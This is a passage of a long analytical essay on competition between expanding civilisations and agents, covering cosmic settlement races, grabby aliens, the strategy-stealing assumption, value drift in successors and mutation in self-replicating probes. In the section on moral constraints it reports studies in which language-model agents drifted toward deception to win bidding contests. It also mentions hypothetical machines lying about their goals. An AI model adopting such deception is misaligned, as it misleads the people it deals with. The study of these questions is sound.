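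All these results assume that nobody can take a place from whoever claimed it first. Sandberg argues that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy can defend its claim with a scorched-earth policy, threatening to destroy its resources before an invader gets them. The invader would then have used more resources on the attack than it gained. He recognises that this fails against an invader with goals other than resources. The threat would not deter locusts, who would want the resources burned, or anyone who only wanted a rival gone.

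### How much would a race burn?

In his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith describes locusts that reach a galaxy and burn it as fast as possible to travel 1% faster to the next one. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would think this crazy, and could agree with its rivals not to do it. Locusts would refuse such an agreement because they want to burn resources. Carlsmith says that how bad this would be depends on the physics of space colonisation, in which he is not an expert. A probe already moving at more than about 0.99c could not go 1% faster without exceeding the speed of light.

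A commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would be much easier than attack in space, so leaving locusts unchecked "maybe loses ~20% of the value in expectation". That figure is roughly the chance that territory turns out to be hard to hold, multiplied by the loss of nearly everything if it does, rather than an estimate of the share of resources a race would burn. The commenter also listed reasons for doubt, including that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge.

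People also disagree about whether a race to settle space would waste much even if nobody fought. One view in a related online discussion is that a tiny fraction of the available resources can send an enormous number of probes at almost top speed, so using more gains nothing. The reply is that settlers could still gain by sending more ships, including warships.

The reply came with a simple model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends an amount c of what it owns, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to spending. Player A ends up with

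(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

In equilibrium each player spends 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what they own, and ends up with 0.75. If they had split the second galaxy equally without racing, each would have had a whole galaxy. The race therefore destroys a quarter of the total.

The result depends on the size of the prize. If players who own one galaxy compete for ten more, they burn the one they own, which is only one galaxy out of eleven. If they then burn those ten in a race for the last hundred, they have burned 11 out of 111, or about 10%. Nobody has a reason to burn the last hundred, because there is nothing left to race for. The model also assumes that extra spending always wins a larger share. Sandberg's calculations contradict this assumption if spending buys only speed, but leave it open if spending buys more ships.

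After spending part of the previous year on the question, another participant put only about a 30% chance on uncoordinated settlement squandering most of the galaxy's resources. The participant noted that Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost, despite the phrase "burning the cosmic commons". The papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth of the resources, such as most of the starlight emitted during the race to settle.

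A race for speed alone would probably waste little. The case for heavy waste is stronger if settlers fight, or build fleets to win contested systems, but the evidence for and against this is poor. Sandberg himself warns that settlers who lose contact before agreeing on rules could cause major waste. He cites an argument that resources could be worth up to 10^30 times more in the far future, when a colder universe would make computing more efficient. If so, even a modest war early on could waste far more than the probes use.

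### Selection between civilisations

The competitors considered so far all come from one planet. Civilisations that began on different planets might also compete for space, and writers disagree about which kind would do best.

Sagan and Newman expected selection to favour peace, since aggressive societies would destroy themselves with their own weapons. In a passage Hanson quotes, they add that the survivors must be adapted to live with others in mutual respect, and that this must be true of every state and individual "with very high precision". They also assumed that the populations of advanced civilisations would not grow, so the survivors would expand very slowly.

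The opposing argument is that even if most civilisations stay at home, a single one that expands can fill the empty space. Armstrong and Sandberg's result strengthens this argument, because an expanding civilisation could have reached us from another galaxy. According to a comment in SciTechDaily on their paper, if advanced civilisations all refrain from colonising, the tendency must be so strong that not one across billions of galaxies and billions of years chose to do it.

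If each civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of ever expanding, the chance that none of 10 million expands is about e^−10, or 1 in 22,000. Expanders can also be rare and still hold nearly all the territory. If one civilisation in a thousand takes a million galaxies and the others keep one each, the expanders have 99.9% of the settled galaxies.

Even if Sagan and Newman are right about aggression, they could be wrong about expansion, because a civilisation can live in peace with its neighbours and still settle every uninhabited star. Their argument also has to assume that peaceful societies stop growing, which doesn't follow from those societies surviving the invention of terrible weapons.

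This would be selection in Price's sense, since the amount of space a civilisation holds would depend on its traits. But it would be a single round of selection, with little of the repeated copying and change that Godfrey-Smith requires for full evolution. It would favour a willingness to expand, and perhaps speed. A civilisation that expanded at 0.9c to create happy lives would gain as much territory as one that expanded at the same speed without any purpose.

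### Olson's model of expanding civilisations

The physicist S. Jay Olson has modelled what such civilisations would do to the universe as a whole, starting with *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). In his models, civilisations appear rarely and at random, and each spreads outwards in a sphere until it meets others.

In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), two numbers describe each scenario. One is the speed of expansion, v, which is the same for everyone. The other, α, says how often expanding civilisations appear in a given volume. Olson combines these with an estimate of how the rate of appearance has changed over cosmic history. That estimate gives a weighted volume of space and time, s, of about 1,268 (in cubic billions of light-years times billions of years), from which light could have reached us by now. The expected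 number of civilisations that began in that region is αs. If v is a fraction of the speed of light, the expected number that would already have reached a given place is αsv³. For random events, the fraction of the universe that is still empty is therefore

e^(−αsv³).

Suppose that αs is 1, so that on average one expanding civilisation began near enough and early enough for us to see it. If all such civilisations expand at 0.5c, about 12% of the universe is already full, and an observer in an empty region should expect to see at most 0.88 of them on average. At 0.9c, about 52% is full, but the observer should expect to see at most 0.27 on average. Fast expanders are harder to spot in advance because they arrive soon after their light does. An empty sky is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is expanding quickly.

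*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival and travel speed* (2021) splits α into two factors, α = γq, where γ measures how often civilisations like ours appear and q is the fraction of them that go on to expand. Sagan and Newman in effect claim that q is close to zero. The paper uses the Self-Indication Assumption, a rule for reasoning about one's own existence that favours theories with more observers in our position, and so raises the estimate of γ. If we accept this rule and still see no expanding civilisations, we have some reason to think that q is low, which would make humans less likely to reach other galaxies.

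An earlier paper in the series, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion of life* (2015), lists the model's main weaknesses. The model treats the universe as uniform, which is wrong on small scales. It uses a rough approximation for the rate at which civilisations appear, although even substantial changes to that rate have little effect on the conclusions. It also assumes that all civilisations behave in the same way, which matters most for selection because expanders who all move at one speed can't outcompete one another. If one civilisation in the model were 10% faster than the rest, it would fill 33% more space in the same time before meeting anyone.

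### Grabby aliens

In 2021 Hanson returned to the subject with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call civilisations "loud", or "grabby", if they expand, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent others from arising there.

Their model begins with the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. If a planet must pass through n very unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation, its chance of having completed them all by time t rises roughly as t^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has about a million times the chance. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so most civilisations ought to appear far in the future. *optimistic resolution of the fermi paradox*, an EA Forum post, concludes from this kind of reasoning that humanity is among the first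 1% of civilisations of its type that will ever exist.

Hanson and his co-authors explain our early date by a deadline. Grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, and after that nobody new can appear, so everyone who appears at all must do so early. The model has three inputs:

- the number of hard steps, which they estimate from the timing of events in Earth's history;
- how often grabby civilisations appear, which they estimate by treating humanity's date as typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin;
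- the speed of expansion, which must be a large fraction of the speed of light, since otherwise we would probably see them.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud, or "grabby", civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Another result bears on Sagan and Newman's work. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, we can expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes grabby.

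These estimates depend on a long chain of reasoning from very little data. Nobody knows how many hard steps there were, and Earth is the only example. If planets around small stars can't support complex life, perhaps because of flares, humanity is not so early and there is less to explain. Treating our date as a random draw is also controversial, since we aren't grabby yet and may never be. Carlsmith calls the reasoning "very fancy" and prefers the simpler explanation that the sky is empty because life is extremely rare and the universe is very big. He wouldn't be surprised if there were nobody else within reach.

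Sandberg shows that settlers' best targets depend on how densely civilisations are distributed. If civilisations are scattered at random, with an average of one per cubic gigaparsec, the nearest is typically about 0.55 gigaparsecs (1.8 billion light-years) away. Settlers should then concentrate on targets at roughly that distance, because nearer regions contain few galaxies and others will already have claimed most of the galaxies farther away. If civilisations are so rare that two expanding ones would meet only beyond the edge of the reachable universe, settlers need not worry that aliens will claim their targets first.

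A member of Carlsmith's audience asked whether a civilisation that limited competition at home would lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose to fully grown power-maximisers, or get caught in wasteful arms races with them. If claimed territory is safe, though, aliens could take only what the civilisation hadn't yet reached. It could also forbid its colonies to race one another and still expand as fast as physics allowed.

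## Can agents with good values copy the strategies that win?

Shulman's happy settlers kept up with the Locusts by behaving exactly like them until the race was over. The strategy-stealing assumption generalises this idea to say that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

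The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, ignore it, and follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. The proof works only when both players have the same moves available and only one can win. Real competition doesn't always meet these conditions, so Christiano's version is an assumption rather than a theorem.

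### Acting alike until the end

In the usual example, a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy minds competes with a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both need energy, factories, defences and allies, and both can bargain or fight. They have no reason to behave differently until one starts making minds and the other starts making paperclips.

If that is right, they also have the same fitness. Suppose the utilitarian starts with 99% of all resources and the paperclip maximiser with 1%. Both grow at the same rate, so their shares never change. Bostrom's argument fails here because agents who postpone what they value lose no competitive advantage. The values that shape the far future would then depend on who had resources at the start and on whether anyone's values later changed.

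People could have others compete for them. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values protect. When parents hire a security guard, they supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children benefit. Similarly, people who could no longer earn a living in competition with machines might own machines that competed for them. Christiano hopes that AI systems could earn money and provide protection while their owners took as long as they liked to decide what they wanted. In the meantime, the systems would gather "flexible influence", meaning resources useful for almost any purpose.

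A critic of Christiano's post replied that such a system might be worse at planning than its rivals. A machine that defers to its owner may have to respect the owner's mistakes, or drop a clever plan that the owner can't follow, whereas a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can work backwards from that goal. Christiano answered that owners would still want, on reflection, to gain resources and stay in control, even if they couldn't judge which resources mattered. He conceded that some people might hand their resources to a machine with other goals because they thought it was a good idea at the time.

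### Mutual waste and built-in disadvantage

Carlsmith thinks that Alexander's essay on Moloch treats two problems as one, though they need different solutions. In the first, as with the fish farms, every party ends up worse off than it needed to be. In the second, some values in themselves put the agents who hold them at a disadvantage.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Two rivals are settling 100 empty galaxies. If they travel at the same speed, each gets 50. If one travels faster by burning 10% of every galaxy it reaches, it takes 60 and has 54 galaxies' worth of resources left, while the other gets 40. If both burn 10%, each takes 50 and has 45 left. Each rival does better by burning, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither burned.

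If one agent wants happy minds and the other wants paperclips, their values handicap neither of them, and both have a reason to seek an agreement that avoids the waste. Arms races have the same structure, since both sides would rather keep smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Such agreements may be hard to enforce, but Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make these commitments easier.

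Now replace the paperclip maximiser with locusts, which want to burn resources and so would refuse any agreement. The utilitarian can copy them and keep 45 galaxies' worth, or refuse to burn anything and keep 40. If keeping up meant burning 90% of every galaxy, copying would leave it with only 5. The locusts, by contrast, would have lost nothing they wanted. The utilitarian can steal their strategy, but only at a cost that they don't share. (Sandberg's figures suggest that burning so much would gain very little speed, so the size of this handicap may be small in practice.)

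Carlsmith admits that locusts are a slightly unfair test. Someone could invent a rival with an advantage over almost any set of values, so it would be astonishing if the assumption held against every possible competitor. The practical question is which competitors will arise. Carlsmith suspects there is steady pressure towards locusts, because an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain an edge over one that wants it only as a means. Similarly, Christiano noticed that human organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand readily, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values.

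### Other ways to be at a disadvantage

Locusts are the clearest counterexample on Carlsmith's list, but several others, such as moral constraints, are closer to ordinary life. A paperclip maximiser will lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it, but a good agent may refuse. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), researchers let agents built on language models revise their own strategies for bidding contests, with winning as the only goal. The agents drifted towards heavy deception, and deceptive strategies also transferred better to nine new kinds of contest. Agents guided towards honesty could still win often, but the researchers concluded that honesty took more computation and more complicated rhetoric.

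Deception doesn't always win. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) started with equal numbers of cooperative agents, deceptive agents and agents that only maximised their payoff, and used replicator dynamics to model how their shares changed. In one of its games, the payoff maximisers tended to take over. Both experiments are artificial, and liars would probably do worse where they had a reputation to lose. Bad agents can have constraints too. A warlord whose code of honour forbids retreat is at a disadvantage against one without a code.

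The winning strategy may also do harm. Suppose digital workers produce 10% more when driven by fear than when they enjoy their work. A paperclip maximiser would use fear. A utilitarian could do the same and plan to create happy minds later, but would have to count every frightened worker as a loss. Using fear might be worth it in a short race, but not in one that never ended. Bad agents can have the same handicap if the best strategy involves something they hate. A tyrant who can't bear criticism will fall behind if societies that allow it invent things faster.

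Good agents may have vulnerable people to protect. In a war fought with engineered diseases, a side that includes living humans needs shelters, filters and medicine that a side made up of machines does not. Supporting people would eventually take a trivial share of a civilisation's resources. Ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each would need 10^14 watts, less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Threats are more worrying, because an enemy could hold the same people hostage and demand far more than the resources needed to support them. A bad agent has this weakness only if it also cares about something fragile, as a dictator might care about his family.

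Some values may be easier to spread than others. People need to talk to each other to work out what they want, but Christiano points out that every such conversation is also an opportunity for manipulation. Each side can gain by leaving things out or playing on the other's fears, and each has a reason to become cleverer quickly to do this better. They could think separately, but then they would learn less from each other and might not trust each other when they met again. Differences in how persuasive values are seem at least as likely to hurt bad values as good ones. Few people would give money to a machine that openly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, although the machine could lie about its goals.

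Reckless agents can gain an advantage by not stopping to think. Carlsmith imagines one that adopts a strategy involving a great deal of suffering, which would have horrified it if it had asked itself whether it minded. Commenters on his talk suggested that a race to launch space probes would have a similar effect. A group that wanted to reflect for a century before settling space might find every contested galaxy already taken.

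They also mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If it is possible, someone with few resources might be able to wreck everyone else's future, and copying that strategy would not help anybody. One commenter guessed there was a 40% chance that agents in our universe could trigger vacuum decay.

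Even a careful planner can lose to a rival that minds disaster less. A critic of the assumption illustrated this with a game between two players, A and B. Player A values its own victory at 3, a victory for B at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and has three options:

- press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster;
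- surrender, so that B wins;
- pass the button to B, who then has the same options with the roles reversed.

If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

On its turn, B would press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes, 1.8 if it presses the button and 2 if it surrenders. So A surrenders, which is the best option by its own standards. But A loses because of its goodwill, since if it had placed no value on B's victory, it would have pressed the button and probably won. The original proof about noughts and crosses doesn't apply here, because both players can lose badly in this game.

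Recklessness also harms the reckless. Christiano mentions careless people who build an AI that turns on them, and communities that reason so badly that they keep making mistakes about the world. Competitors with more accurate beliefs would normally overtake them. Removing this check slightly frightens him, even though he wants to protect people's thinking from competitive pressure.

### The cost of keeping one's values

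The assumption also requires that whoever finally uses what was won still has the original values. In a long competition, that may be a distant successor of the original agent. An agent that cares what its successors want has to check them, a step that an agent happy with any successor can skip. Humans already face a version of this choice. Some people give to charity while young because they fear losing the wish to. Some religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith, which can make it harder for them to gain knowledge and power.

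Many people who think about advanced AI expect values and competition to "decouple". On this view, machines will be able to pass on their values perfectly, so the mixture of values that exists when this becomes possible will never change. One sceptic thinks there is a more than 30% chance that competition will instead keep shaping values indefinitely, at least to some extent. The sceptic argues that agents that value hard work would presumably outcompete agents that value pleasure. The pleasure-lovers could respond by working hard now and enjoying themselves later, but this works only if they can ensure, without giving anything up, that their later selves and successors still want to enjoy themselves.

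Invented numbers again make the point clearer. Suppose that without any checks, 95% of a group's successors keep its values. Checks that use 1% of the group's resources raise this to 99%, and checks that use 5% raise it to 100%. Compared with a rival that accepts any successor and checks nothing, the group's success at passing on its values in each generation is

- no checks: 1.00 × 0.95 = 0.95;
- moderate checks: 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98;
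- complete checks: 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.95.

Moderate checks are best, and perfect copying does no better than careless copying. Selection would therefore favour some stability in values, but less than the maximum. Even with the best level of checking, the group falls behind the indifferent rival by 2% per generation. After 100 generations, its size relative to that rival would be 13% of what it was at the start.

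If complete checks instead reduced the group's relative size by one part in a billion per generation, the group would lose only 0.1% over a million generations. The debate therefore depends mostly on how many resources the checks use. One critic of the sceptic's argument thought that they would soon use almost none. On this view, machines that can take stars apart might, within a thousand years, need about one joule to verify a successor, and they would have every reason to check it ten times. Most of the work would be discovering how to verify successors, and they would need to discover this only once.

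The sceptic replied that the task gets harder with each generation of machines. A superintelligent machine could easily make sure of the values of a mind as simple as a human's, but its successor would be another superintelligence, possibly built on entirely new principles. Keeping a component labelled "goals" unchanged might not help, because a complex machine's behaviour need not follow from any single component. The sceptic added that the most powerful human societies have not been those that tried hardest to keep their members' beliefs the same. This is weak evidence, since authoritarian societies have other disadvantages and nobody has yet been able to inspect another person's values directly.

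Both sides may be right about different periods. While designs are changing quickly, each new one needs fresh checks, and careless designers can get ahead by skipping them. Once designs stop improving, a successor can be an exact copy, which is easy to check against the original.

If competition does keep shaping values, the effect is not all bad, because selection would also work against fanatics with fixed goals. A paperclip maximiser would have to check its successors as carefully as a utilitarian would. The sceptic expects the winners to be more like an unknown alien species, and guesses that a future they controlled would be about 10% as good as one controlled by humans.

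### Selection for patience

Christiano argued in 2013 that competition might even help altruists. Animals don't plan for the distant future, and parents can't choose their children's values, so evolution has worked through short-sighted drives. Foundations have a similar problem, because each new generation of staff pulls them back towards the values of the people available for hire. He thought that if agents could plan far ahead and choose their successors' values, selection would favour patience, and the people with the most influence in a thousand years would be those who care today about what happens then.

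Economists have proved something like this for investors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied which consumers survive in the long run and which vanish, in the sense that their consumption falls towards zero. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they work through a simple case in which the same random event can happen in every period and everyone can bet on it. Each trader has a discount factor β, which says how much the trader values consumption in the next period compared with now. With a β of 0.99, next year's consumption counts for 99% as much as this year's. Each trader also has a survival index,

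s = ln β − I,

where I measures the error in the trader's beliefs. It is the average of ln(true probability / believed probability), weighted by the true probabilities, and it equals zero for someone whose beliefs are correct. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

In one version of the model, traders spend a share 1 − β of their wealth each year and invest the rest, dividing it between outcomes according to how likely they think each one is. More patient traders have a higher β, so they save more, and traders with more accurate beliefs put more money on the outcomes that occur. If two groups have equally accurate beliefs but βs of 0.99 and 0.98, the more patient group will go from 1% of the wealth to 99% in about 905 years.

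Patience can also make up for being wrong. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, but one trader believes the chance is 60%. The error is I ≈ 0.020, so with a β of 0.99 the trader's index is about −0.030. A trader with perfectly accurate beliefs and a β of 0.96 has a lower index, −0.041, and will vanish. The mistaken trader will own almost everything, and prices will reflect the mistake for ever.

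The index doesn't include what traders like to consume, so in the model a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser who are equally patient and well informed can both survive. This comes close to proving the strategy-stealing assumption, but only for a world where nobody can steal, fight, lie or change the law.

The economic conditions are also demanding. The result can fail unless markets are complete, meaning people can bet on or insure against every possible event. Total resources must not grow too fast. Kogan, Ross and colleagues show that markets eliminate poor forecasters if total resources are bounded or if there is a limit on how strongly traders dislike risk, but that the result can't be extended much further. Massari found in *Market selection in large economies* (2019) that with very many tiny traders, attitudes to risk affect survival as well. In some cases the market then selects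 against people with correct beliefs, although prices still end up accurate. The limit on resources might hold in a far future in which growth has ended, but complete markets are hard to imagine across a galaxy, where news of a default could take thousands of years to arrive.

In the model, altruists benefit only if they are willing to wait, because helping people now counts as consumption. Suppose altruists own 99% of all wealth and give away 2% of their wealth each year, while misers own the other 1% and spend 1% of theirs. After about 905 years, the misers will own 99%. An altruist who cares about future people as much as present ones might save as much as any miser. That patience would be an advantage over people who care mainly about their own near future, but not over a rival with equally distant goals, such as a patient paperclip maximiser.

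Christiano accepts that machines might gain once, at the start, from human impatience. Suppose that humans own 99% of all resources, but only a tenth of that belongs to people who care about the distant future, while machines own 1% and care only about that future. Once the impatient humans have spent their share, the machines will hold 1 / (9.9 + 1), or about 9%, of what remains. A critic objected that even one such loss could eliminate a large part of the universe's potential value.

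Hanson doubts that caring about the future is enough. In *On Evolved Values*, he considers someone whose actions are making the colour purple more common. That person is still losing the evolutionary game if the traits that lead people to promote purple are reproducing less than rival traits. Purple will eventually decline too, unless it helps those traits spread. The same would apply to altruists who increased happiness for a while but left fewer successors like themselves.

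*Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper that examines Christiano's 2013 argument, raises two further doubts. People with our values may not gain disproportionate influence, even if no fanatics compete with them, and those who gain it may still fail to make the future go well. Christiano's optimism doesn't require altruists to win outright. He suspects that resources spent deliberately on doing good create far more value than resources spent on anything else, so altruists could create most of the future's value with only 1% of the resources.

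## Would self-replicating machines evolve away from their design?

Shulman's plan to race first and enjoy the results later requires probes that still follow their original instructions after billions of years of copying. If copying introduced errors, and some of them helped the faulty probes multiply, selection could replace the original design with one its makers never wanted.

### Von Neumann's automaton

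The mathematician John von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, worked out how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. A machine tool is usually more complicated than the things it makes, so one might expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. Von Neumann thought this was true only below some minimum level of complexity. His self-reproducing machine has four parts:

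- a constructor, which builds whatever machine a description specifies, using parts that float around it;
- a copier, which duplicates any description;
- a controller, which makes the constructor build a new machine, makes the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate inside the new machine and releases it;
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller.

Because the copier supplies the description separately, the description doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on for ever. The machine therefore uses the description both as instructions to follow and as a pattern to copy without following it. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, five years before the structure of DNA was discovered.

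Changes can be inherited because the copier duplicates the description, including any mistakes in it. A changed description produces a changed machine that carries the same change in its own description. If the change affects the constructor, copier or controller, the new machine usually can't reproduce. But the description may also specify an extra device that has nothing to do with reproduction. If the change affects only that device, the new machine and its descendants reproduce as well as before but make a different device.

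Self-replicating machines could meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, but this doesn't show that they would evolve far. Von Neumann also designed a version that runs on a simulated grid of cells. When two researchers completed a similar machine in 1995, its body took up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315. Machines of this kind are so fragile that most random changes destroy them.

### The error threshold

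Most faulty copies will be worse than the original at reproducing. Whether the design survives then depends on how common the faulty copies are and how much worse they do. Let Q be the share of the original's copies that are perfect, and let a be the number of successors that the original leaves for every one that a faulty version leaves. Compared with the faulty versions, the perfect machines multiply by aQ in each generation, so the design persists only if

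aQ > 1.

A machine's original design persists only if a large enough share of its copies are perfect, a limit called the error threshold. If the original leaves 10% more successors than faulty versions do (a = 1.1), that share must be more than 1/1.1, or about 91%. If 95% of copies are perfect (Q = 0.95), the original settles at (aQ − 1) / (a − 1) = 45% of the population. If only 90% are perfect, it eventually disappears, even though every faulty version is worse at reproducing.

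Longer descriptions need more accurate copying. If a description has L bits and the copier gets each one wrong with probability u, about e^(−uL) of the copies are perfect. The original design then persists only if uL < ln a, where a is its replication rate divided by that of the mutants. With a 10% advantage (a = 1.1), the average copy must contain fewer than 0.095 errors, however long the description is.

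A faulty version that reproduces better than the original will spread even if all later copying is perfect. The makers would have to prevent it from arising, or destroy it.

### How accurate could copying be?

Shulman guessed that a probe might have to carry many exabytes of data. One exabyte is 8 × 10^18 bits. If a probe copies each bit wrongly with a probability of 10^−15, every new description contains

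8 × 10^18 × 10^−15 = 8,000 errors,

which is far too many.

Now suppose the probe makes three copies independently and, for each bit, keeps the value that at least two of them share. A bit will be wrong only if two copies have an error in the same place. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3 × (10^−15)² = 3 × 10^−30, and the expected number of errors falls to

8 × 10^18 × 3 × 10^−30 = 2.4 × 10^−11.

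Over a million successive copies, the expected number of errors is 0.000024, so the odds against even one are about 40,000 to 1. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches involve only two generations of copies, and a relay with stops involves about 47.

Descriptions can also deteriorate in storage. In 1982, according to the digest Science Frontiers, letters to the magazine Physics Today warned that radiation in space might alter a machine's programs and memories, and so change its objectives. If a long flight damaged one bit in a billion in each stored copy, a majority vote among three copies on arrival would leave about 24 errors. With five copies, the expected number of errors would be about 8 × 10^−8. The probe could also compare its copies regularly during the flight and repair them before much damage built up.

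### What voting can't prevent

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a flaw in the copier or a burst of radiation could change the same bit in several copies at once. If this happened to only one bit in 10^20, it would cause 0.08 errors per copy, or 80,000 over a million copies. A fault that common would probably show up after a few dozen test copies, but those tests would miss one that appeared only after a million years in space.

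Sabotage is deliberate, so it can get past checks that catch random errors. A checksum, a number calculated from the data and stored with it, will reveal most accidental changes, but an attacker who rewrites the description can calculate a new checksum. Digital signatures are harder to forge, as long as the attacker hasn't stolen the secret key. If an attacker alters two of the three copies in the same way, the altered version will win the vote.

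Probes may also learn after launch and pass on everything they have learned, including any unwanted change in their goals, to their copies. Designers could prevent this, but each generation would then start with knowledge that might be billions of years out of date.

Deliberate redesign is probably the most serious omission. If a probe invents a better engine, it has to rewrite the description, and perfect copying will then preserve the new version as faithfully as the old one. Engineers can probably make random copying errors too rare to matter, but this doesn't settle the earlier dispute about how much effort it takes to check a new kind of successor. The effort required also affects whether an AI's goals could become locked in.

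### Runaway probes

Sagan and Newman thought that advanced civilisations would be peaceful, but they were much less hopeful about self-replicating probes. Wiley (2011) recounts their dispute with the physicist Frank Tipler in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. Estimates from that period suggested that such probes could fill the galaxy in four million to 300 million years. Tipler therefore argued that if other civilisations existed, their probes should already be here. Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 that no wise civilisation would build them, because a mutation might cause the probes to destroy their makers, or to escape all limits on reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

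Tipler had already conceded that mutation was a danger, but thought engineers could build in restrictions that would stop any mutated probe from working. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. He also compares the danger to cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley estimates that even if probes were no better protected than cells, the risk of a cancerous probe would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

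That comparison makes the probes look safer than they are. An exabyte is nearly 700 million times the information in the human genome, so the mission would copy several thousand times as much information as the body does. A runaway probe might also consume a galaxy, whereas a tumour kills only one person. Tipler's side of the argument is stronger without the analogy, because engineers can use methods such as majority voting to copy information far more accurately than cell division does.

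Wiley adds that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and would notice if its offspring were dangerously abnormal. He argues that if we can't imagine a group of wise human explorers becoming a cancer, we shouldn't expect probes to become one. But wise explorers might well change their minds about their mission. A probe that can judge its offspring can presumably also redesign them, so intelligence would make accidental change less likely and deliberate change more likely.

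A ban on self-replicating probes would be hard to maintain. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, argues that civilisations are not unified, and that with good enough technology a few people could launch a fleet illegally.

### Probes that wear out

Errors might also stop probes from spreading. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, bases this idea on ribosomes, which make the proteins in living cells. Ribosomes are partly made of proteins, so they help make their own replacements. If they are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level. If not, each generation makes worse ribosomes than the last until the process collapses, which biologists call an "error catastrophe".

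Kowald argues that the same could happen to a probe's tools for cutting, welding and measuring, even if its software never changed. In von Neumann's terms, the constructor would deteriorate while the description stayed perfect.

In Kowald's toy model, each generation of probes works 95% as well as the one before. Replication takes longer as quality falls, and stops altogether when quality reaches 10%. This happens after

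ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 ≈ 45 generations.

If the stars are 5 light-years apart, the probes can never get more than 225 light-years from home. At 1% of the speed of light, they take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100. The galaxy could therefore contain many civilisations, each surrounded by its own small sphere of probes, and we would be unlikely to see any of them.

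Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid this, but thinks they would have no reason to. Greater accuracy means more checks, more rejected parts and more machinery, all of which slow replication. Beings who lived for a few thousand years at most would care little about stars that their probes reached after 40,000 years. This explanation of why no probes are here has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's account of peaceful civilisations, because a single exception could fill the galaxy.

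The model also leaves out selection. Suppose some lines of probes lose 1% of their quality per generation instead of 5%, and their copies inherit this lower rate. These lines could travel about 1,150 light-years, and every probe more than 225 light-years from home would belong to one of them. Selection at the frontier would then favour accurate copying, even if the designers had preferred speed.

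### Predators and prey

Some mutant probes might eat others. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that this could explain why nobody has seen any probes, since predators might keep the numbers down. A finished probe would be a convenient source of refined materials. Forgan tested the idea with equations that biologists use for predators and prey. At a single star they are

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − cNP

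dP/dt = eNP − mP.

Here N is the number of prey probes and P is the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate b when they are rare, and the star can support at most K of them. Predators eat prey at a rate set by c, reproduce from what they eat at a rate set by e, and die at rate m.

The number of predators is steady when N = m/e. With the values Forgan uses in one example, a star that could support 20,000 prey ends up with 1,000, along with about 430 predators. He then linked 500 stars in a network and let probes travel between them. Depending on the settings, the populations settled down or kept oscillating, but large numbers of prey survived. If each of the 500 stars kept 1,000 prey, there would still be half a million, so a 95% reduction by predators would not be enough to hide the probes.

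Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that Forgan's predators starve without prey. A mutant probe could presumably still mine asteroids. When Chen and colleagues add this ability, the original probes die out, provided that mutants living on raw materials alone multiply faster than they die. The mutants needn't be better miners than the originals. In one example, mutants without prey would grow at a rate of only 0.75, while the originals would grow at 0.99 if nothing ate them. The mutants still take over because they eat the originals and the originals don't eat them.

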